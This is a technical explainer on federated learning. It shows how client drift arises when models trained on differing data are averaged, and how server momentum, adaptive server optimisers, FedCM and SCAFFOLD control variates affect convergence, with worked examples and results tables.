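# Momentum and model averaging on differing data: from federated learning to large-model training across data silos

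## What goes wrong when models trained on different data are averaged?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. Each party trains its own copy of the model on its own data, and the parties periodically average their copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph would help train better keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is private. Hospitals, banks and companies with records they cannot share face the same problem.

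Averaging works well when the model copies are trained on similar data. When the data differ, the shared model can improve very slowly or settle on parameters that are not the best for the combined data. Momentum, a running sum of past updates, is one remedy. Here, a worker is any participant that trains its own copy, such as a phone, a hospital or a computing cluster (federated papers usually say "client").

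### The objective and the gradient step

Write x for the model's parameters, a list that may run to billions of numbers. Worker i has a loss function f_i(x), which measures how badly a model with parameters x does on that worker's data. With n workers, the goal is the x that minimises the average loss:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ f_i(x)

McMahan and colleagues weight each worker by its share of the training examples, so f is the loss on all the data combined. The two formulas agree when every worker has the same number of examples.

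The gradient ∇f(x) gives how fast the loss f rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. One step is x ← x − η∇f(x), where the learning rate η scales the step. In practice, a worker estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Momentum replaces the latest gradient g with a running sum m of past ones: m ← βm + g, then x ← x − ηm. With the common setting β = 0.9, a gradient loses a tenth of its remaining weight at every step, so m is roughly the sum of the last ten gradients. Successive gradients that agree add up and make the steps up to ten times larger, while gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel.

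### Federated averaging

One round of federated averaging goes as follows.

1. A server picks some fraction of the workers at random and sends them the shared model x.
2. Each chosen worker takes H steps of SGD from x, using only its own data. These are the local steps.
3. The workers send their new models back.
4. The server averages them, and the average becomes the new x.

Participation is full if every worker contributes to every round and partial otherwise. With H = 1 and full participation, the procedure is ordinary SGD on f, because averaging the models x − ηg_i gives x minus η times the average gradient. The method is meant to be used with larger H. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone uploads at 1 MB per second or less and takes part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, so computation is negligible compared with communication. With many local steps, they needed 10 to 100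 times fewer rounds than with synchronised SGD.

McMahan and colleagues trained two small neural networks on separate random samples of 600 images of handwritten digits, then averaged them. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either when they had started from the same parameters. Federated averaging meets this second condition because it restarts all its workers from one shared model every round.

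Writing step 4 in terms of pseudo-gradients makes momentum possible. A worker's pseudo-gradient is the model it started with minus its final model, which treats its total movement over the local steps as a single gradient. *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes step 4 as subtracting the weighted average of these pseudo-gradients from x. The server could also feed that average into any other optimiser, as it does in server momentum.

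### Averaging without a server

Some networks have no server. In gossip averaging each worker exchanges models only with its neighbours. Lin, Karimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Global Momentum*, write the basic method as

x_i ← Σ_j w_ij (x_j − η g_j)

Every worker takes a gradient step, then replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. The weights w_ij form the mixing matrix, which has a zero wherever two workers have no link. Each row sums to 1, so the result is a proper average. Each column also sums to 1, so mixing never changes the average model across the network.

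Suppose four workers in a ring hold single numbers as their models, with values 4, 0, 0 and 0. In each exchange, every worker replaces its model with the equal-weight average of its own model and its two neighbours' models. After one exchange, the first worker and its neighbours hold 4/3, and the worker opposite still holds 0. The average of the four models stays at 1, while the sum of squared distances from it falls from 12 to 4/3. The consensus distance is how far the models lie from their common average.

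Lin and colleagues assume that each exchange multiplies the squared consensus distance by at most 1 − ρ, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Researchers call such a number the spectral gap because it comes from the difference between the mixing matrix's largest eigenvalue, 1, and the second largest. For the ring of four, ρ is 8/9. With the same weights, it is about 0.1 for a ring of 16 and about 0.025 for a ring of 32, so information travels slowly around a large ring. A server that averages all models at once has ρ = 1.

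In a gossip network, no worker ever holds the common average x̄. *FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020) formulates the problem as minimising the sum of the f_i(x_i), where each worker has its own copy x_i and all the copies must be equal. Gossip enforces this equality only approximately, and each worker computes its gradient at x_i as a stand-in for x̄. The copy is therefore a consensus estimator, an estimate of the average whose error is the worker's distance from x̄. Mixing shrinks this error, and gradient steps on different data enlarge it.

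In federated averaging, the clients' estimates of the average model also spread apart during the local steps, though they are exact at the start of each round. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) combines the two designs by alternating several local steps with several gossip exchanges, so an operator can bring the models closer to consensus by communicating more.

### What it means for data to differ

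If each worker receives a random share of the training examples, each f_i equals f in expectation, and the data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Otherwise the data are heterogeneous, or non-IID, and a worker's loss may be "an arbitrarily bad approximation to f", as McMahan and colleagues point out.

Convergence proofs need a number for this. The usual one is the heterogeneity bound ζ², a ceiling on how far the workers' gradients lie from the overall gradient:

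(1/n) Σ ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² for every x

If all workers have the same loss function, ζ² can be zero. The bound is convenient, but even a very small example can violate it.

### Client drift with two workers

Let the model be one number x, and give two workers the losses

f₁(x) = ½(x − 1)² and f₂(x) = (3/2)(x + 1)².

Worker 1's loss has gradient x − 1 and its minimum at x = 1, while worker 2's loss has gradient 3(x + 1) and its minimum at x = −1. The joint minimum is at x = −0.5, where the average gradient, 2x + 1, is zero. It is closer to worker 2's minimum because worker 2's loss has three times the curvature.

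Now run federated averaging with learning rate 0.1, exact gradients and both workers in every round. One gradient step multiplies worker 1's distance from its own minimum by 0.9, and worker 2's by 0.7. After ten local steps the factors are p = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 and q = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. Starting from x, the workers end at

x₁ = 1 + p(x − 1) and x₂ = −1 + q(x + 1),

and their average is ½[(q − p) + (p + q)x]. The procedure comes to rest where this average equals the x it started from. Solving for x gives the fixed point

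x = (q − p) / (2 − p − q) ≈ −0.197.

With a single local step p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, and the same formula gives −0.2/0.4 = −0.5, the right answer.

If training starts at the optimum, x = −0.5, ten local steps take worker 1 to 0.477 and worker 2 to −0.986, which average to −0.254. The true gradient at −0.5 is zero, but the pseudo-gradient is −0.246, so the server moves the model away from the optimum. The workers' movement towards their own minima, and the bias it leaves in the average, is called client drift.

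The error comes from how averaging weights the two private minima. The correct answer weights them by steepness, 1 to 3. Averaging after ten local steps instead weights each minimum by how far its worker has moved toward it. Worker 1 covers 65% of the way and worker 2 covers 97%, a ratio of about 1 to 1.5. Worker 2 nearly reaches its minimum in the first few steps, so its later steps barely move it. With very many local steps, both workers reach their minima, the weights become equal, and the average settles at 0, halfway between the two.

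Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, derives the same kind of fixed point for any number of workers and parameters with quadratic losses. Its position does not depend on the outer step size, the factor by which the server can scale the averaged update. Adding momentum only at the server does not move it either, because the model stops changing only where the averaged pseudo-gradient is zero. For general convex losses, Pathak and Wainwright show that with more than one local step, a fixed point requires the gradients along the workers' local paths to cancel, and these usually do not cancel at the minimum of f. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proves that, for a distributed linear regression problem with a small constant learning rate, one local pass leads to the optimum and several lead to a sub-optimal point.

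A smaller learning rate reduces the error. These are the fixed points of the two-worker example, where the right answer is −0.5:

| Learning rate | 1 local step | 10 local steps | 100 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.500 | −0.197 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | −0.500 | −0.466 | −0.201 |
| 0.001 | −0.500 | −0.497 | −0.463 |

For small learning rates, the error is close to (3/8)η(H − 1). *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) gives the same proportionality to η(H − 1) for quadratic losses in general, along with the usual advice to lower the learning rate gradually during training.

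Following this advice takes more communication. At learning rate 0.1, reducing the model's distance from the fixed point to 1% of its starting value takes 3 rounds with ten local steps per round, and 21 rounds with averaging after every step. With ten local steps, the same reduction takes 24 rounds at 0.01, more than averaging after every step needs at 0.1, and about 230 rounds at 0.001. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) discusses a compromise, which is to take many local steps early on, when the model is far from any good answer, then switch to averaging after every step.

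Drift can occur even when gradients are exact and every worker participates in every round. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) construct losses on which federated averaging with two or more local steps still has an error of order G²/R² after R rounds under these conditions. G measures how much the workers' gradients differ and is related to ζ.

### Which differences do the damage

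The fixed point moves away from the joint minimum only if the workers' losses differ in both curvature and the location of their minima. If worker 2's loss in the example were ½(x + 1)², the workers would still have different minima, but p would equal q and the average would settle at 0, the correct joint minimum. If instead the losses had different curvatures but the same minimum, both workers would move toward that minimum. Accordingly, Patel's bound on the error contains the product of the distance between the workers' minima and the difference between their curvatures.

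In linear regression, curvature depends on the inputs, so a difference in curvature is covariate shift, as when two hospitals see patients of different ages. The position of the minimum depends on how inputs relate to answers, so a difference in position is concept shift. Patel and colleagues find that the fixed point stays close to the optimum if either shift is small.

In the two-worker example, no finite ζ² holds for every x, because the average squared gap between the workers' gradients and the overall gradient is (x + 2)², which grows without limit as x moves away from −2. Patel and colleagues prove that, for quadratic losses, a finite bound over all x requires every worker to have the same curvature, in which case averaging has the correct fixed point. Theorems that assume a global ζ² therefore exclude quadratic losses with different curvatures, the simplest instance of the problem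 they address, unless something keeps x within a limited region.

Averaging can be slow even when the workers' losses share a minimum. Patel and colleagues give an example with two parameters in which worker 1's loss depends only on the first and worker 2's only on the second. After unlimited local steps, each worker has its own parameter right and has not changed the other, so averaging only halves the remaining error each round. An outer step size of 2 would remove the error in one round here, but they construct another case in which an error of order 1/R remains after R rounds, whatever the step size and however many local steps the workers take.

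Pathak and Wainwright call a shared minimum unrealistic and add that workers who had one would gain little from collaborating. The example also qualifies the second claim, because its two workers share a minimum that neither can find alone.

### How experiments make data uneven

Nobody can write down the fixed point for neural networks, so researchers vary how uneven the data is across workers and measure the result. The standard method comes from *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019). It draws each worker's class proportions (the fraction of cats, of lorries and so on) from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such sets of proportions. When the distribution's concentration parameter α is very large, every worker gets the same mix of classes. As α approaches zero, each worker holds a single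 class.

Hsu and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, among 100 workers with 500 images each. Training on the pooled data reached 86.0% accuracy. When the workers' class mixes differed most, federated averaging reached only 30.1%, and adding server momentum raised this to 76.9%. Differing mixes also made training more sensitive to the learning rate. Rates across two orders of magnitude worked well when the mixes were similar and enough workers took part in each round, but only carefully tuned rates worked when the mixes differed and few workers took part.

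Lei and colleagues ran a wider range of models, up to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. They measured test accuracy on text classification (20 Newsgroups), image classification (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and a set of language-understanding tasks (GLUE).

| α | GRU, 20 Newsgroups | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Large, ImageNet | DeepSeek-R1-32B, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.8% | 57.0% | 80.7% | 82.9% |
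| 1 | 75.2% | 57.4% | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| 0.1 | 74.7% | 54.2% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 64.7% | 52.6% | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| 0.001 | 44.2% | 47.9% | 77.7% | 60.5% |

Most of the damage occurs below α = 0.1, where each worker holds data from close to one class. Larger models were not evidently more robust. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 22 points between the top and bottom rows, while the much smaller image model ViT-Large lost 3. The models were also tested on different tasks, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the task using this table.

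Drift seems to explain the fall in accuracy as α shrinks better than the account Lei and colleagues give. They attribute the losses to the distance between the workers' private minima, which they say raises the lowest average loss that any model can reach. In the two-worker example, that lowest average loss is 0.75, at x = −0.5, though each worker alone could reach zero, and drift adds about 0.09. But if workers hold equal amounts of data, f is the loss on the pooled data, and dealing the same examples out differently does not change f or its minimum. Changing α instead changes the path the workers take, which suggests that drift is the cause. Lei and colleagues also find that late in training the shared model circles within a region between the private minima unless the local learning rate decays, which fits drift better.

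α also describes labels and nothing else. Two workers with the same class proportions, one with daylight photographs and one with night-time ones, count as identical.

### Scarce bandwidth and private data

People train models separately for two reasons, which papers often conflate. The first is that a single owner may have processors in several places with slow links between them, and wants to average rarely to save time. The second is that the data belong to different parties who are unwilling or not allowed to release them. Lin and colleagues distinguish scaling in large data centres from learning on data that stay with phones, sensors or hospitals, and associate the difficulty of heterogeneous data mainly with the latter.

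An owner short of bandwidth can shuffle the data before training and send each site a random share, so that every f_i is close to f and local steps introduce little bias. The owner might still leave different data at different sites to avoid copying it, but can reverse that choice if the model suffers. Hospitals cannot redistribute their patients' records at random, and a phone holds what its user typed, so the training method has to handle the differences between the f_i. Good results on shuffled data are therefore evidence that a method can save bandwidth, but they don't show whether it would work between separate owners.

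## How is momentum added to federated averaging?

The simplest way is to change only the server's last step. At the end of a round the server holds Δ, the average of the workers' pseudo-gradients, and plain federated averaging subtracts it from the shared model x. With server momentum, the server keeps a running sum v, which starts at zero, and updates the model as follows:

v ← βv + Δ
x ← x − v

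Hsu and colleagues named this method FedAvgM. Setting β = 0 gives plain averaging. The workers compute and send the same things as in plain averaging, because v stays on the server. This suits phones, which may take part only once, so the server cannot rely on them to store anything between rounds.

The Nesterov form, which Hsu and colleagues used in their experiments, updates v in the same way but then takes a different step:

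x ← x − (Δ + βv)

Under the first rule, a pseudo-gradient moves the model by Δ in its own round, βΔ in the next and β²Δ in the one after. The Nesterov form applies Δ and βΔ together immediately, then β²Δ in the next round. The total movement is the same, but the model responds sooner to the newest round.

Workers can also use momentum in their own training, but this is riskier. A worker's successive gradients mostly point in similar directions because they come from the same data, so momentum moves the worker further towards its own minimum and increases client drift. Sattler, Wiedemann and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning from Non-IID Data*, found that local momentum of 0.9 slowed federated averaging whenever workers used batches of fewer than 20 images, even when the data were IID. They advise against local momentum when data are uneven and few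 workers take part in each round. *FedImpro* (2024) sets local momentum to zero in its baselines for the same reason. In another design, used in *Momentum Benefits Non-IID Federated Learning Simply and Provably* (2023), the server sends its running direction to the workers, who blend it into every local step. This design has different convergence theorems from the others.

### What momentum does over a few rounds

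Suppose the pseudo-gradient for one parameter is 1 in every round, because all the workers' data push it the same way. For a second parameter it alternates between 1 and −1, because the server happens to draw workers with pictures of cats in one round and of lorries in the next. With β = 0.9, the server subtracts these amounts:

| Round | Agreed parameter | Disputed parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
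| 2 | 1.90 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3.44 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 9.95 | −0.52 |

Plain averaging would move both parameters by 1 each round. With momentum, the steps on the agreed parameter grow towards 1/(1 − β) = 10, and the steps on the disputed parameter shrink towards 1/(1 + β) ≈ 0.53.

Real disagreements do not alternate so regularly. If the sign of the second pseudo-gradient is random in each round, its typical step is about 2.3, larger than in plain averaging but less than a quarter of the agreed parameter's step. Cancellation also requires the sign to change within the last ten rounds or so, roughly how far back v reaches. Pu, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Server Averaging for Federated Learning* that phones train only when idle, so the available workers change with the time zone. If one region dominates for many rounds, v accumulates that region's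 direction.

The larger steps help with client drift only indirectly. Server momentum doesn't change the biased point where the model settles, so the operator still has to lower the local learning rate to limit drift. Momentum then recovers some of the lost speed, because it is useful when each round makes little progress. In the earlier two-worker example with ten local steps, server momentum of 0.9 cuts the rounds needed at a local rate of 0.001 from 230 to about 80. At a local rate of 0.1, plain averaging needs only 3 rounds, but the same momentum makes the model overshoot and swing back, and it takes almost 90.

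### From speech recognition to phones

The idea is older than FedAvgM. *SlowMo* (Wang, Tantia and colleagues, 2019) traces it to block-wise model update filtering, a 2016 method by Kai Chen and Qiang Huo that was common in speech recognition by 2019 but had no convergence proof. SlowMo came with a proof. FedAvgM appeared the same year with experiments on uneven data, and *Towards Efficient Synchronous Federated Training* (2021) describes the two methods as independent.

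*Faster On-Device Training Using New Federated Momentum Algorithm* (Huo, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedMom, a version with Nesterov momentum. Shortly afterwards, *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) placed all of these methods in one framework, FedOpt, in which the operator chooses one optimiser for the workers and another for the server. Federated averaging is the case with SGD in both places and an outer step size of 1. The framework is still used for language models in *Oblivionis* (2025), a toolkit for federated training and unlearning that offers FedAvgM and several of the adaptive methods for combining the workers' updates. DiLoCo also uses Nesterov momentum as its outer optimiser.

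### Momentum on unevenly split images

Hsu and colleagues' gain from 30.1% to 76.9% on CIFAR-10, at the most uneven split, came from a large search. They tested eight values of α, which produced splits ranging from similar class mixes across workers to nearly one class per worker. Training lasted 10,000 rounds. In each round, 5, 10, 20 or 40 of the 100 workers trained a small convolutional network for one or five passes over their own images. They tried local learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.3 and six values of β: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.997. They kept the outer step size at 1 and did not lower the local learning rate during training.

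With 5 workers per round and one local pass, accuracy with momentum stayed above 75% at every α, while plain averaging fell to around 35% as the data became more uneven. In many settings momentum came close to the 86.0% from training on pooled data. The momentum search covered six times as many settings, including β = 0. Its best run therefore could not be worse than the best plain run and had some advantage from luck alone, but this can't plausibly explain a gap of 47 points.

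Momentum made tuning harder. Hsu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), where η is the local rate. At α = 1, when many workers took part in each round, effective rates across two orders of magnitude gave reasonable accuracy. With few workers, that range could shrink to one order of magnitude, and the researchers had to combine a low local rate with high momentum to keep the workers' updates from diverging. Momentum of β = 0.997 multiplies the local rate by about 333, so a local rate of 0.0003 gives an effective rate of 0.1. More local passes also required a lower effective rate.

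### Slow momentum in a data centre

SlowMo applies the same rule with a change of units. If γ is the local learning rate, x̄ the average of the workers' models after their local steps and α the outer step size (not the Dirichlet parameter), the update is

u ← βu + (x − x̄)/γ
x ← x − αγu

Dividing by γ keeps the running sum on the same scale when the local learning rate changes during training, as it does under a decaying schedule.

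Wang and colleagues tested slow momentum on image classification with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 32 workers, and on English–German translation, using 8 workers with eight graphics processors each. They added it to workers that already used Nesterov momentum or the Adam optimiser in their local steps. The workers averaged their models every 12 steps. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

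| Task | Local steps only | With slow momentum | Averaging every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.73% | 93.20% | 92.66% |
| ImageNet | 69.94% | 73.24% | 76.00% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 26.62 | 27.14 | 27.17 |

Slow momentum recovered about half of what infrequent averaging had lost on ImageNet and nearly all of it on translation. It added little overhead, and an ImageNet step took 282 milliseconds, compared with 420 when averaging at every step. When Wang and colleagues added slow momentum to training that already averaged at every step, they saw no improvement. This suggests that it compensates for infrequent averaging and is not a better optimiser in general.

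Wang and colleagues describe no experiments on unevenly split data, and their workers were servers on one ordinary network, so the results are more relevant to saving bandwidth than to training across separate data owners. The best β was usually between 0.4 and 0.8, lower than in the phone experiments, and multiplied the effective step by about 1.7 to 5.

### Adaptive server optimisers

Reddi and colleagues went further and gave the server an adaptive optimiser, one that sets a separate step size for each parameter. Their FedAdam applies the Adam optimiser to the averaged pseudo-gradient:

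m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)Δ
s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)Δ²
x ← x − ηm / (√s + ε)

Here m is the momentum, s tracks the recent squared size of each parameter's pseudo-gradient, η is the outer step size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. The factor (1 − β₁) makes m an average instead of a sum, so the step does not grow by 1/(1 − β₁). FedAdagrad instead adds up all past squares in s, and FedYogi changes s more gradually.

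Dividing by √s helps most when some parameters rarely receive updates. In a language model, a worker whose data lack a certain word sends almost no change for that word's parameters. If the word is rare, s stays small for those parameters, so they change by a large amount when it does appear.

Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on seven tasks, fixing momentum at 0.9 and tuning the local and outer step sizes for every method. For CIFAR-10 they gave 500 workers 100 images each, with α = 0.1, and drew 10 workers per round. The Stack Overflow tasks used posts from 342,477 real users. This table shows six of the tasks. The effective step is the local step size times the outer step size, multiplied by 10 for methods with momentum.

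| Task | Plain averaging | Server momentum | FedAdam | Effective step, plain | Effective step, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Handwritten characters | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 56.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 19.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
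| Stack Overflow, tags | 30.0 | 36.9 | 65.8 | 100 | 1,000 |

Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for tags, where they are the share of correct tags among the model's top five guesses. Momentum gave large gains on the CIFAR and Stack Overflow tasks and almost none on the other two. Most workers in the handwritten character task had examples of every class, so momentum had little unevenness to correct. Adaptive steps gave a large further gain only on Stack Overflow, where most words are rare. *Towards Efficient Synchronous Federated Training* reports that FedYogi consistently beat FedAvgM, but the two tied on CIFAR-100 at 52.4%, and FedAvgM led by 0.1 points on Shakespeare.

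The adaptive methods were also easier to tune. For FedAvgM, the best outer step size fell as the local rate rose, so the operator had to adjust the two together. On most tasks, FedAdam and FedYogi worked well over a wide range of local rates for a given outer step size.

FedAdam, like FedAvgM, stops moving only where the averaged pseudo-gradient is zero, and client drift shifts that point. This qualifies the claim in *Client-Centric Federated Adaptive Optimization* (2025) that server-side adaptive optimisation mitigates client drift. Reddi and colleagues similarly note that convergence in their theorems requires lowering the local learning rate over time, since lowering the outer step size leaves the drift in place.

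### Is the gain only a larger step?

When updates stay constant, momentum of 0.9 eventually makes each step ten times larger, so plain averaging with an outer step size of 10 might do just as well. In the two-worker example with a local rate of 0.001, plain averaging with that step size takes 21 rounds, compared with about 80 for momentum, though the example has one parameter and no randomness.

An outer step size of 10 fails when some parameters train much faster than others. Suppose one round of local training moves one parameter 2% of the remaining distance to its resting point and another parameter 50%. Multiplying these updates by 10 moves the first parameter 20% of the way, but moves the second five times the remaining distance. The second overshoots and ends up four times as far from its resting point as before, and its error quadruples again in every later round. Momentum of 0.9 with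 an outer step size of 1 diverges only if a single round of local training covers more than 3.8 times the remaining distance.

The early experiments do not show whether momentum helps beyond enlarging the effective step. Hsu and colleagues never gave plain averaging an outer step size above 1, so it could take larger steps only by raising the local learning rate, which increases drift. Huo and colleagues trained models on the handwriting of 3,500 people and on lines from 125 Shakespeare characters, with two workers per round. Their momentum method, FedMom, converged faster than plain averaging at similar local rates, especially low ones. A tenfold larger effective step would produce the same pattern.

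Reddi and colleagues' tuning is a much better test. On CIFAR-100, the best plain run and the best momentum run had the same effective step, 0.32, and momentum was still 7.7 points ahead. On CIFAR-10, momentum won with a smaller effective step. On the other tasks where it won clearly, it used a step ten times larger. For every task, the settings they searched also let plain averaging match momentum's effective step, by using the same local rate and ten times the outer step size, but they never selected that combination. They selected settings by training loss, not accuracy, and the settings were about a factor of three apart, so small differences could have gone either way, but a gap of 7.7 points is harder to explain like this.

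In later work, too, plain averaging seems to work best with modest outer steps. *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* (2025) reports a best outer step of 1.5 for a small convolutional network, where 2 was also tried, and 1 for a larger network, where 1.5 was also tried. *FedExP* (2023) computes a new, larger outer step in each round, and with server momentum added, it was faster on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than tuned FedAvgM or FedAdam. This suggests that momentum does more than enlarge the step, although *FedExP* calls the result preliminary.

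Cancellation on its own seems to help less. Pu and colleagues had the server replace the shared model, every 10 to 40 rounds, with the average of its last two to five versions. This damps swings between rounds without making any step larger. They trained on handwritten digits with 100 workers, each holding at most four different digits. Plain averaging took an average of 309 rounds to reach 98% accuracy, and their method took between 264 and 310 across twelve settings. Most of the gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Server momentum therefore probably helps by combining long steps where rounds agree with cancellation that makes steps of that length safe.

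An outer step size of 1 with momentum of 0.9 has become the usual starting point, but it is not always the best setting. *Federated Automatic Differentiation* (2023) started from these values and adjusted both during training, which almost always worked better than keeping them fixed.

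## When does momentum make convergence independent of how the data differ?

In the two-worker example, plain averaging with ten local steps settles at −0.197, while the right answer is −0.5. Server momentum, whether ordinary or Nesterov, changes how fast the model settles but not where, because the model still rests only where the averaged pseudo-gradient is zero.

Drift arises in the local steps, so a remedy has to reach them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FedCM*, send the shared running direction m to the workers. A worker whose local model is y, with fresh gradient g, then takes steps

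y ← y − η(a·g + (1 − a)·m)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the fresh gradient. The direction m is the same for every worker and stays fixed for the round. After H steps, the server averages the workers' models into ȳ and updates

m ← (x − ȳ)/(ηH), then x ← x − γm,

where γ is the outer step. The new m equals a times the average of the round's fresh gradients plus (1 − a) times the old m. It is therefore a running average, with a in the role of 1 − β, and setting a = 1 gives plain averaging.

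Once the shared model stops moving, m is zero and the local step shrinks to y ← y − aηg, so the workers drift as if their learning rate were aη. With η = 0.1 and a = 0.1, the model settles at −0.466, the same point plain averaging reaches with a learning rate of 0.01. With a = 0.01, it settles at −0.497. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to a but never reaches zero.

The blend does not speed up convergence in this example. If the server replaces its model with the workers' average each round (γ = ηH), the model overshoots and takes about 45 rounds to come within 1% of its resting point, compared with 24 for plain averaging at a learning rate of 0.01. The example has one parameter and exact gradients, so momentum has no noise to smooth.

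### The theorem for full participation

*Momentum Benefits Non-IID Federated Learning Simply and Provably*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, analyses the same algorithm under the name FedAvg-M. The theorem assumes that every worker participates in every round and that each worker's loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. It also assumes that gradients computed on random batches are correct on average, with variance at most σ². It does not require convex losses or a heterogeneity bound ζ². The two-worker example satisfies these assumptions with L = 3, although no finite ζ² bounds its heterogeneity.

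Let D be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. With n workers and R rounds, and up to a constant factor, the theorem bounds the average over all rounds of the expected squared gradient ‖∇f(x)‖² by

√(LDσ²/(nHR)) + LD/R

A small value means the model spent most rounds near a point where the training loss is flat. That point may not be the best one, and the theorem does not cover accuracy on new data.

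The first term comes from noise and shrinks with the total number of gradients, nHR, while the second shrinks only with the number of rounds, R. Extra local steps therefore help in this bound only once the noise term dominates, which happens after about nHLD/σ² rounds.

The proof tracks the gap between m and the true gradient ∇f(x). In each round, new errors enter m because the shared model has moved, the batches are noisy, and the workers computed their gradients at y instead of x. Differences between the workers' data add no error of their own, because when every worker participates, the average of the ∇f_i(x) is ∇f(x) by definition, however much the individual gradients differ.

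The data can still matter indirectly, since a worker with a steep loss moves further from x during its local steps. Earlier proofs used ζ² to limit that distance. Cheng and colleagues instead use smoothness to bound each worker's gradient by its size at the start of training plus L times the distance the shared model has moved since. The only constant they need is G₀, the average squared gradient of the workers at the initial model, which is finite for any data. A small enough local learning rate then makes the workers' movement negligible.

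So the data differences do not affect the convergence rate, but they do limit the permitted learning rate. Among other conditions, ηHL can be at most of the order of 1/(aγLR) and of √(LD/(G₀a³R)). When gradients are noisy and training is long, the theorem sets a to √(nHLD/(σ²R)), and neither condition then tightens as R grows. This is why Cheng and colleagues can claim a constant local learning rate. But a falls as 1/√R, so aη, the rate that causes drift, falls with it, as the fixed-point argument requires. With exact gradients, a stays constant and η has to fall as 1/R. The theorem then even allows a = 1, which is plain averaging without momentum.

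Large-batch SGD gets the same rate more simply. Every worker computes H gradients at the shared model without updating it, and the server takes one step with their average. Karimireddy and colleagues list its rate for non-convex losses, which matches that of FedAvg-M and also requires no assumption about heterogeneity. The theorem therefore shows that momentum lets workers take local steps without losing large-batch SGD's guarantee, but not that the local steps reduce the number of rounds.

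Xu and colleagues had proved a weaker result for the same algorithm. Their theorem assumes bounds on both heterogeneity and the size of the overall gradient, and part of its leading term does not shrink with more workers or more local steps.

Their experiments also test heterogeneity only lightly. They trained ResNet-18, an image model, for 4,000 rounds, with an average of 10 workers per round. On CIFAR-10 with 100 workers and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.6, FedCM reached 87.6% accuracy and plain averaging 82.1%. On an even split, the figures were 87.9% and 82.8%. Uneven data lowered plain averaging's accuracy by only 0.7 points, so most of FedCM's five-point lead must come from something else, probably faster progress in a fixed number of rounds. The best weight on the fresh gradient was about 0.1. At 0.01, the model oscillated and finished at 85.9%.

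### Control variates for absent workers

With partial participation, the cancellation at the heart of the proof fails. The average gradient of the workers who happen to be present is not ∇f(x), and m inherits the difference. SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, deals with this by remembering every worker. Each worker stores a control variate c_i, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps c, the average of all the c_i, including those of absent workers. The local step is

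y ← y − η(g_i(y) − c_i + c)

The worker subtracts its own typical gradient, c_i, and adds the typical gradient across all workers. At the end of the round, it replaces c_i with the average of the gradients it computed during that round.

In the two-worker example, the gradients at the optimum x = −0.5 are −1.5 and 1.5. Once c₁ and c₂ hold these values, c is zero and both corrected steps are zero, so the model stays at −0.5 for any number of local steps. Starting from x = 0 with control variates at zero, learning rate 0.1 and ten local steps, SCAFFOLD reaches −0.498 in 7 rounds. Averaging after every step takes 24 rounds to come as close, so the local steps reduce communication here.

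Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD converges without assuming a bound on heterogeneity when only s of the n workers take part in a round. The part of its rate that does not depend on noise is (LD/R)·(n/s)^(2/3). Cheng and colleagues' SCAFFOLD-M blends the shared direction m into the corrected step, which changes this part to (LD/R)·(1 + n^(2/3)/s). With 1,000 workers and 100 per round, the factor multiplying LD/R falls from 4.6 to 2. With one worker per round, it goes from 100 to 101, so momentum doesn't help. Control variates protect against heterogeneity in both methods, and momentum only accelerates them. Cheng and colleagues' theorem also assumes that every worker has computed control variates on the initial model, so the server has to reach every worker at least once.

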